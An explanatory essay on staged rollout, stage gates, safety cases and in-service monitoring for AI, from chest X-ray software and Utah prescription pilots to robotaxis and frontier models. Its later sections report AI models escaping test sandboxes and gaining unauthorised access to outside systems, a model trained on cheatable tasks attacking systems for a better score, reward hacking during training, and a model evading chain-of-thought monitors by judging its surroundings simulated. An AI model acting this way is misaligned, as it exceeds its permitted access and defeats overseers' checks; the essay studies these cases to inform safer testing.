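Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and a larger sample would not fix that. If both are too easily impressed by polished writing, they will agree on the wrong supplier. The government pays for a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but a reviewer who always agreed would have a perfect disagreement rate of 0 percent and catch none. As with the two X-ray programs, the important question is whether the reviewers make the same errors.

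Synthetic bids also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult, such as missing documents, ambiguous prices and suppliers who hide instructions to the AI in their text. Lee and colleagues warn that the company behind a language model may change it outside the user's control, so the model that scores next year's bids may not be the one they tested.

The 200 cases justify a trial on real bids in which two people still make the decision, but not removing one of those people. Researchers could learn more by planting known errors, such as an expired insurance certificate or a total that doesn't add up, and counting how many each reviewer finds.

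### A safety case for every driverless car

Carmakers will soon need a safety case to get driverless cars approved in much of the world. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the rules that became UN Regulation No. 185. The regulation covers systems that do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that a manufacturer must show that its system meets the benchmark of a competent and careful human driver, which Britain's draft principles also use.

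The regulation has four main parts. First, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life, which auditors must examine. Second, the manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the test environments must meet strict criteria for credibility. For a simulator, a manufacturer might show that simulated cars brake over the same distance as real ones. Third, the approval authority reviews a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Fourth, the manufacturer must monitor its cars on the road and report significant safety events.

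A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This approach suits learned systems, because developers could tune a car to pass any fixed test, but it leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to let manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a careful driver, without presuming that any method is better than another. The regulation also falls under the 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a car that satisfies the least demanding authority can be sold in the other member countries. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that treaty. They voted for identical rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each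 country decide whether to adopt them.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in its formal notice of 30 July. The secretary of the working party behind the rules also gave January 2027 as the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) wrongly expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the June vote.

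End-to-end driving systems will be hard to analyse step by step. A single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing how to steer, so engineers can't give detection and planning separate error budgets. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan proposed in October that regulators consider special requirements for these systems, because it is difficult to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Engineers can still analyse the steps around the model, such as the check that the car is within its operating domain and the emergency braking system, but they need much more evidence from testing the model as a whole.

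### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The manufacturer writes the safety case for its own product and wants to conclude that the product is safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is among the best-known critics who argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

The classic example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and it failed to deal with the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Habli and colleagues accept that safety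 cases can degenerate into paperwork, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because a program that has read a million X-rays without a known disaster seems safe, especially if nobody has checked the X-rays it cleared.

Defenders reply that the remedy is independent review and a deliberate search for evidence against the claims. For each claim, the hospital could write down in advance what finding would refute it. It could then ask reviewers with no stake in the project to collect earlier X-rays of patients later found to have lung cancer and run them through both programs. These X-rays would include many tumours that radiologists had missed, so the programs' miss rate would be much higher than on ordinary cases and would not by itself show that they had exceeded the budget.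 But if most of the tumours that both programs missed were behind the heart, the reviewers could check whether the original test had included enough tumours there.

Independent review can also become a paperwork exercise. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for failing to do its job properly. The hospital's reviewers would need time, access to the programs and the patient records, and the authority to stop the project if they found a false claim.

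## In what stages should a system be given responsibility, and what should halt it?

Reviewers can miss things too. A hospital that accepts the safety case can still limit the harm from a mistake in it by handing over responsibility gradually. Each stage ends at a stage gate, a decision point with criteria, fixed in advance, that the system must meet before it gets more responsibility. For the invented hospital that wants AI to clear normal chest X-rays, the stages might look like this, with "abnormal" meaning that an X-ray needs follow-up:

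| Stage | Question it answers | What it cannot show | Who decides | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored X-rays | Do the two programs find known problems? | How they cope with today's patients and equipment | Supplier, then the hospital's reviewers | 430 abnormal X-rays, none missed by both programs |
| Silent trial | Does the whole process work on live cases? | How staff react to its results | Hospital safety board | At most 12 of 1,944 abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared |
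| Use under review | Do radiologists catch its mistakes? | What happens when nobody checks | Safety board, with the radiologists' agreement | Radiologists catch all of 30 planted errors |
| Unsupervised use on one scanner | Is it safe when reports go out unchecked? | How it does on other scanners | Safety board, within what the regulator allows | At most 9 of about 1,670 abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared in a year |
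| Gradual widening | Do the results hold elsewhere? | Very rare failures | Safety board, one scanner at a time | The same limit on each new scanner |

### How many X-rays a gate needs

The hospital will accept one wrong clearance per 100 abnormal X-rays. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 abnormal X-rays without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the process meets this limit. One in ten of its eligible X-rays is abnormal, so it would have to collect about 3,000. A hospital where only 5 percent are abnormal would need about 6,000. A single miss raises the requirement by more than half:

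| Misses | Abnormal X-rays needed | All X-rays, if 10 percent are abnormal | All X-rays, if 5 percent are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 | 9,480 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 12 | 1,944 | 19,440 | 38,880 |

A gate that allows no misses in 300 abnormal X-rays takes only about three weeks, but it rejects most good systems. A process that misses 0.5 percent of abnormal X-rays, half the limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time. The same process would have about an 80 percent chance of passing a gate that allows up to 12 misses in 1,944 abnormal X-rays, but that gate takes about 20 weeks.

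The hospital has to choose one row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 300 abnormal X-rays, extends the trial to 474 after one miss, and extends it again to 630 after another. Each test is valid by itself, but a process that is exactly at the limit gets three chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent, and further extensions would raise it more. Statisticians can design trials with several planned looks at the data, but they set a stricter standard for passing at each look to compensate.

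The hospital also has to define what counts as a miss before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who want the project to go ahead will find it easy to believe that an overlooked shadow was too small to matter.

### Watching without acting

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases and staff record its outputs but do not act on them. For example, radiologists read every X-ray as before without seeing the AI's output, so its mistakes cannot harm anyone.

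Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran such a trial on a model that predicts which babies with swollen kidneys have an obstruction (Kwong et al., *The silent trial*, 2022). On stored data the model had scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients it scored 0.50, so a hospital that had gone straight from stored data to treatment would have been making decisions with a useless model. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed since the model's training. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

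A silent trial can miss some failures. If the radiologist and the AI both overlook a tumour, their records agree and nobody notices. The hospital can have a second radiologist re-read a sample of the X-rays that both cleared, and check a year later which of those patients developed cancer. When driving software is tested this way, its choices have no effect on the traffic. If the software would have braked but the human driver doesn't, what happens next differs from what would have happened with the software in control.

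### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State and federal laws technically bar AI programs from doing this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system may only renew existing prescriptions and cannot change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

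The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctors' review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals every month. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

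The evidence from before the pilot was thin. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, partly by its own founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug. The first phase therefore had to provide much of the evidence that a silent trial would have provided, although the reviewing doctors could see the AI's answer.

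Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on a small sample that the company's own doctors reviewed. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information, so a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the renewal recommendations. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of these. Across both kinds of decision, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85 percent of the time.

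Doctronic's agreement rate is 85, 91 or 97 percent, depending on the definition, and the contract sets no pass mark. A later agreement with another company, Legion, includes pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system for renewing psychiatric drugs must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which is higher than any of Doctronic's three figures.

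Legion's gates are less strict than they look, because the samples are small. Four disagreements in 250 would pass, yet that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.7 percent. The gates may also be strict about the wrong thing. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds for psychiatric drugs, a 98 percent gate might require more agreement than two doctors would reach. A better gate would count the errors that could hurt someone. Utah has doctors grade each disagreement for risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists none above "minor-to-moderate" at about three months.

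The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a patient's fainting spells, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. Even 1,250 renewals without serious harm would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that such harm happens in fewer than about 1 in 420 renewals.

Utah has been patient with Doctronic, which was still in the first phase after seven months. The state has also started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. But the programme is growing quickly. In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It is one of three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots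 for drug management, women's health*). This time the state launched the pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Results from Doctronic's renewals are weak evidence about a different company's system that decides whether to start treatment, so Nolla's system has to pass every stage, starting with the first.

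### City by city

Waymo repeats a similar sequence wherever it expands. Staff first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then with no one behind the wheel and only employees as passengers, and finally with the public. In San Francisco, employees began riding without a driver in March 2022, and anyone could book a ride from June 2024. Waymo also adds new types of road in stages. Employees in Phoenix began taking driverless trips on motorways in January 2024, and the public could take them in three cities from November 2025.

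Who decides whether a self-driving car company may move to the next stage depends on the state. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a driver, to test without one, and to deploy, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Texas required no such permit when Waymo opened to the public in Austin in March 2025, so the decision was essentially Waymo's. Waymo has published the kinds of criteria it reviews before a release, but outsiders generally don't know the thresholds a release must meet. They can check the crash record afterwards, but not whether Waymo ever changed a threshold to fit a result.

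### Degrees of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from people. At level 1, the AI assists a person by presenting information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At level 2, it works in a team with a person, who either directs it (2A) or supervises while it makes some decisions itself (2B). At level 3, the AI decides and acts, and a person either steps in when the system raises an alert (3A) or does not supervise it at all (3B). The agency's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels.

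The scale describes how the work is divided, while the hospital's stages describe how much evidence the hospital has. Comparing them shows a gap in the hospital's plan. The AI is at level 1B while radiologists approve every report, but it moves straight to 3B once reports go out unchecked, even if a radiologist re-reads the X-rays two days later. The hospital could add a stage in between, in which the software prepares a normal report and sends it after four hours unless a radiologist objects.

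### Setting an alarm

Once a system is in service, somebody has to keep collecting and reporting evidence on its safety, as UN Regulation No. 185 will require of carmakers. This in-service monitoring is only useful if the operator has decided beforehand what result would make it stop using the system.

When the X-ray process covers every scanner, its limit of 50 wrong clearances a year averages about four a month. If the process runs exactly at that limit, chance alone will produce seven or more in about 13 percent of months, so an alarm set at seven would go off falsely in most years. An alarm set at ten would go off falsely about once in eight years. But if the rate of wrong clearances doubled, the alarm at ten would detect it in the first month only 33 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the alarm at seven. The hospital could investigate when a month's count reaches seven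 and halt the process when it reaches ten.

These figures assume that radiologists eventually re-read every X-ray the software clears. If they re-read a random tenth, they will find only about one wrong clearance a quarter. An alarm set at four a quarter would go off falsely about as rarely as the monthly alarm set at ten, but it would take about a year on average, rather than three months, to detect a doubling of the miss rate. Utah's third phase, which reviews 5 to 10 percent of renewals, has the same weakness. It would be safer to keep reviewing every case for a while after each expansion and reduce the sample later.

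### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Some events should halt a system after a single occurrence. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

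The suspension was justified even though a human driver caused the crash and one crash is very weak evidence of a fleet's crash rate. Until Cruise changed the software, any car in the fleet might have done the same thing with a person underneath it. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to fix the problem.

The department also said that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the whole video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. When monitoring depends on a company's own reports, a regulator should treat a serious omission as a reason to halt the system. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

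The same case shows how quickly approval at a gate can turn out to be wrong. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a collision with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, an option that a regulator able only to approve or ban would not have had.

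### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these were in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused.

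In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update. Waymo cars continued to pass buses afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

None of the 19 incidents injured a child, so they did not appear in the crash statistics, where Waymo does very well. A monitoring plan has to count dangerous behaviour as well as harm. It also helps if someone other than the operator does some of the counting, as the district did with its cameras.

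Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an attempted fix. Human drivers do this far more often in total, but the district's police said that about 98 percent of those who get one ticket never get a second. A reasonable stopping rule would have been that if a dangerous behaviour recurs after a reported fix, the cars stay out of the situations where it occurs until outsiders have checked the next fix. In Austin, this would have kept them off the road for a few hours on school days.

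### Who can stop it

Halting should be easier than restarting. In the hospital, any radiologist on duty should be able to switch off automatic clearance, and only the safety board should be able to switch it on again. The hospital must also keep enough radiologists to take the work back. If the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year, switching it off adds about 385 a week to their workload. A hospital that has already cut those jobs can't switch the software off without falling behind on X-rays.

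In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the state's pilot, which it had no power to stop. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, without which patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory.

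The state had the better argument about that phase, but the board's objection will be much stronger when doctors review renewals only after patients have them. The American College of Physicians has raised the same concern about renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. The state's AI office can cancel the agreement at any time, for any reason, and FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a copy of the state law, says the office may immediately remove a company that breaks the terms. But the contract sets no numerical threshold that would oblige the office to act. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group, which would be a good place to agree on one before the second phase starts.

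### Which updates need fresh evidence

A system that passes every gate may soon change. Developers would put off useful fixes if every small update had to go through all five stages, but if updates were all exempt, the gates would apply only to the first version.

For medical devices, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method described. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

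Suppose the supplier of one of the X-ray programs wants to retrain it every six months on images from the hospital's scanners. Its plan could require each new version to match the old one, within a margin fixed in advance, on a fresh set of X-rays, and require the supplier to withdraw the new version if it fails. Using the same test set every time would be cheaper, but after several rounds the developers would have learned what scores well on that set. The plan would not cover extending the program to children, because that changes who the program is for.

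Doctronic's pilot has no comparable arrangement. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found it overcautious. That may be good for patients, but the published agreement rates describe the system before tuning, and a version that approves more renewals will probably also make more mistakes of the dangerous kind. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't require the system to repeat a phase after an update. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's AI office says it isn't in a hurry to see less caution.

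Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls the broader danger "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with much more of it than they had planned. Change control plans guard against this for a single product, but they cannot stop a state or a hospital from approving one product after another, using each approval to justify the next.

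### People who never agreed to take part

Critics of staged release object that it experiments on people without their consent. This objection is weak against silent trials, where the system doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Utah also answers it well, since patients there agree to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point. The objection is stronger against robotaxi trials, because pedestrians can't opt out.

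A small stage imposes a small risk. In the United States, a test fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about 0.01 extra deaths over a million miles. Society already accepts a similar risk from learner drivers, who, like the test fleet, cannot become competent without practice. The comparison holds only if the developer has first done everything it can in simulation and with a safety driver, and if someone stops the trial when the results are bad.

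### Reviewers who stop checking

A more serious objection is that human review, which two of the hospital's stages depend on, gets worse as the AI gets better. People who see a system succeed hundreds of times stop looking for mistakes. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

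*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) illustrates the benefit of a second check with a person who misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 6 percent. If the person defers to the AI, the pair misses 30 percent, more than the person would miss alone.

Radiologists can record their own reading before they see the AI's, which keeps their errors more independent but saves no time. The hospital can also plant X-rays with known problems that the software appears to have cleared, and count how many the radiologists catch. Airports do the same by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. If radiologists catch all 30 planted errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than about one in ten. It should repeat the test every few months, since complacency grows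 with time.

In the first five months, the doctors in Utah asked for more information on 9 percent of the recommended renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything. But the system was new then, and everyone was watching. If the share falls later, the figures alone won't be enough to tell whether the AI has improved or the doctors have stopped reading.

### Disasters too rare for a pilot

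Small stages cannot reveal a failure that happens once in ten million cases, and adding more of them doesn't solve this. But staging can limit how much harm such a failure does before anyone notices. By the rule of three, a system that has handled N cases without a serious failure should have at most about three serious failures in the next N, on average. A developer can stay within that limit by at most doubling the cumulative number of cases at each stage, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

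The limit does not hold for a fault that affects every copy at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers at the same time, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company has since released such updates in steps. A robotaxi operator can do the same by sending new software to 1 percent of its cars and waiting a week before updating the rest. This catches a fault that appears within days, but not one that needs a rare trigger, such as the first heavy snowfall after the whole fleet has updated. For those faults, the operator has to rely on the search for hazards, simple safeguards such as the stopping rule, and keeping some cars on the older version.

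## Do stages and human benchmarks work for general-purpose AI models?

The hospital could plan its stages because its X-ray system had a narrow operating domain. A general-purpose model has no such limits. The same model might explain a diagnosis, draft a tenant's letter to a landlord and rewrite part of a bank's software. Its developer can forbid some uses but cannot list all the others.

The list of hazards therefore remains incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard tests of AI safety, of which 170 covered only known risks with triggers fixed in advance and two looked for dangers that nobody had foreseen. Some harms also build up too slowly for a short test to detect. Ziosi and colleagues cite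 the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

The human benchmark is also hard to apply, because no person does the same job as a general-purpose model. Evaluators can compare a model with radiologists on X-rays and with lawyers on contracts, but no lawyer advises millions of people a day. A model that only matched a competent programmer could still give a criminal the equivalent of a thousand programmers.

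Staged release also assumes that early mistakes are small enough to learn from. Doubling the number of cases at each stage limits the expected number of serious failures in the next stage to about three, but that is too many if one of them could kill thousands of people. And a company can't always go back a stage, because once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy.

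### Thresholds instead of probabilities

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly assess what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, had one for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

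Aviation regulators could derive their limit from decades of accident records, but no comparable record exists for attacks with AI-designed weapons. The probability of such an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which tests of the model can't measure. Developers can at least test a model's abilities before release, so a threshold for those abilities can serve as a stage gate.

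The drawback, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that ability is only a proxy for risk. A model is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only fifty vetted laboratories can, and more dangerous still if a capable terrorist group is looking for help. A threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for access or potential attackers, which makes it hard to tell how strong safeguards need to be. These thresholds also miss harms that don't depend on special skill, such as discrimination.

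The tests can also underestimate a model's ability, because users may later give it more computing time, more attempts or better tools than the testers did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. Some companies treat a threshold as a signal to stop, while others add another set of safeguards at each one. Few policies explain how to add up several risks that are each just acceptable.

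Safety tests rarely supply the missing probabilities. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how often people make such requests. One model refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. Those rates are close, but after weighting by how common each kind of request was, the estimates per 100,000 queries were about 1 harmful answer for self-harm and 7 for hate. This is closer to a measure of risk, but it still leaves out how much harm each answer does.

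Thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which models need closer attention, but they do not show that models below the threshold are safe enough or that the safeguards for models above it are sufficient.

### Small steps, growing risk

Many developers also judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1 percent before any of these models exist. Two companies then take turns releasing a new model every three months. Each approves a release if the risk would be no more than a tenth higher than it was after its rival's latest release.

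| Releases so far | Yearly chance of disaster | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 percent | | |
| 1 | 1.10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 4 | 1.46 percent | 10 percent | 46 percent |
| 8 | 2.14 percent | 10 percent | 114 percent |
| 12 | 3.14 percent | 10 percent | 214 percent |

Every release passes, yet after three years the chance of disaster has more than tripled. If the companies had agreed never to go more than 50 percent above the starting level, the fifth release would have failed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. They also mention a European transport rule that new systems must be no riskier than the best existing ones. That rule also compares each system with its predecessors, but it allows no increase, so the risk cannot build up.

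The companies' reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model that is no stronger than a rival's may prevent very little harm. But releasing it still adds some risk, since attackers can try every model on the market. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each model's safeguards, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting past at least one of five models' safeguards is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

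Developers use several baselines. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI measured help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI. Ziosi and colleagues list others:

| Baseline | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| World without generative AI | Counts all the risk that AI has added | Harder to reconstruct every year |
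| Tools available in 2021 | The date is fixed, so gradual growth shows | Threats and defences have changed since |
| The company's previous model | Easy to test side by side | Total risk can creep up |
| Competitors' models | Shows what withholding the model would prevent | One careless company lowers the bar for all |
| Human performance | Meaningful for a single task | Leaves out speed, cost and number of copies |

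A fixed baseline is better for tracking the risk to society, while a competitor's model is better for estimating what one company's decision will change. A regulator could ask for the risk measured against both.

Researchers can measure the difference from a baseline with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4-point decrease in the success rate to a 24-point increase. A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from a model that might have tripled the success rate. The model should have to meet a margin fixed in advance, like the hospital's diagnostic agent.

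### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case could connect these tests to a limit on harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one in which the chance that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below one in 10 million each year. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 30 million years of use without such an event. The sketch therefore argues that the model is not capable enough to cause one, even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities a disaster would require, and testers show that the model lacks them. The sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in the way people prompt and equip the model. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

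This argument fails once a model has the dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that safeguards will prevent misuse, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, which suggests how hard it is to show that safeguards will hold.

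In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most work on frontier safety cases starts too late because it relies on tests of a finished model. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want evidence from the whole life of the system, including how the developer chose the training data and how the organisation makes decisions.

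Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows what such evidence might look like. Claude models learn partly by practising tasks that software scores automatically, and a flawed task can reward cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after noticing signs of this. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as having problems. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated checks. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model would attack outside systems to get a better score, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

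A safety case based only on tests of the finished model would leave out all of this evidence from development, which bears directly on how far to trust the model. Ziosi and colleagues raise a deeper problem that more such evidence would not solve. They argue that safety cases suit mature technology, and that a well-organised argument may create false confidence when nobody can list the hazards.

### From selected organisations to the public

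Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how a company can stage access when it cannot limit a model to one task. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the company withheld the model from the public because of safety concerns. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that the model did about as well as other recent models on separate hacking tasks. It seemed to be better at combining the tasks into a long attack, which a test of one skill at a time would miss.

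In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Automatic filters check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited work, such as writing malicious software. Some requests go to a weaker model instead. Selected partners can use a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

The hospital's stages add more cases of the same kind, but Anthropic's second stage added a different kind of user. The organisations chosen in April wanted to defend their systems, so their good experience is weak evidence of what attackers would try in June. The first stage was still useful because it gave defenders time to fix flaws before the public had a similar model. But the decision to release Fable 5 had to be based on evidence about its safeguards. Partners using a model without those safeguards also need their own rules, and at the end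 of August Anthropic was still developing security practices for organisations using Mythos 5.

### When the test itself causes harm

By then, models under test had already reached real systems outside the test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and it later found a fourth from January. In all four, the testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

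In July, AISI had a separate incident during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. If those nine are among AISI's 10, models acted this way in only one of the other 79 runs. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

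Unlike an X-ray program in a silent trial, an AI agent acts during the test, so the test stage needs its own safety argument before the first run. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI accepts the central requirement that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic admits that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and now asks testers to cut off internet access by default, check this before every test, tell the model what is off limits and run a monitor that ends the test if the model goes too far. These measures should make a repeat less likely, but the layers can fail together, like a car's two pedestrian detectors. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's written reasoning would have missed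 the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

### Models that recognise tests

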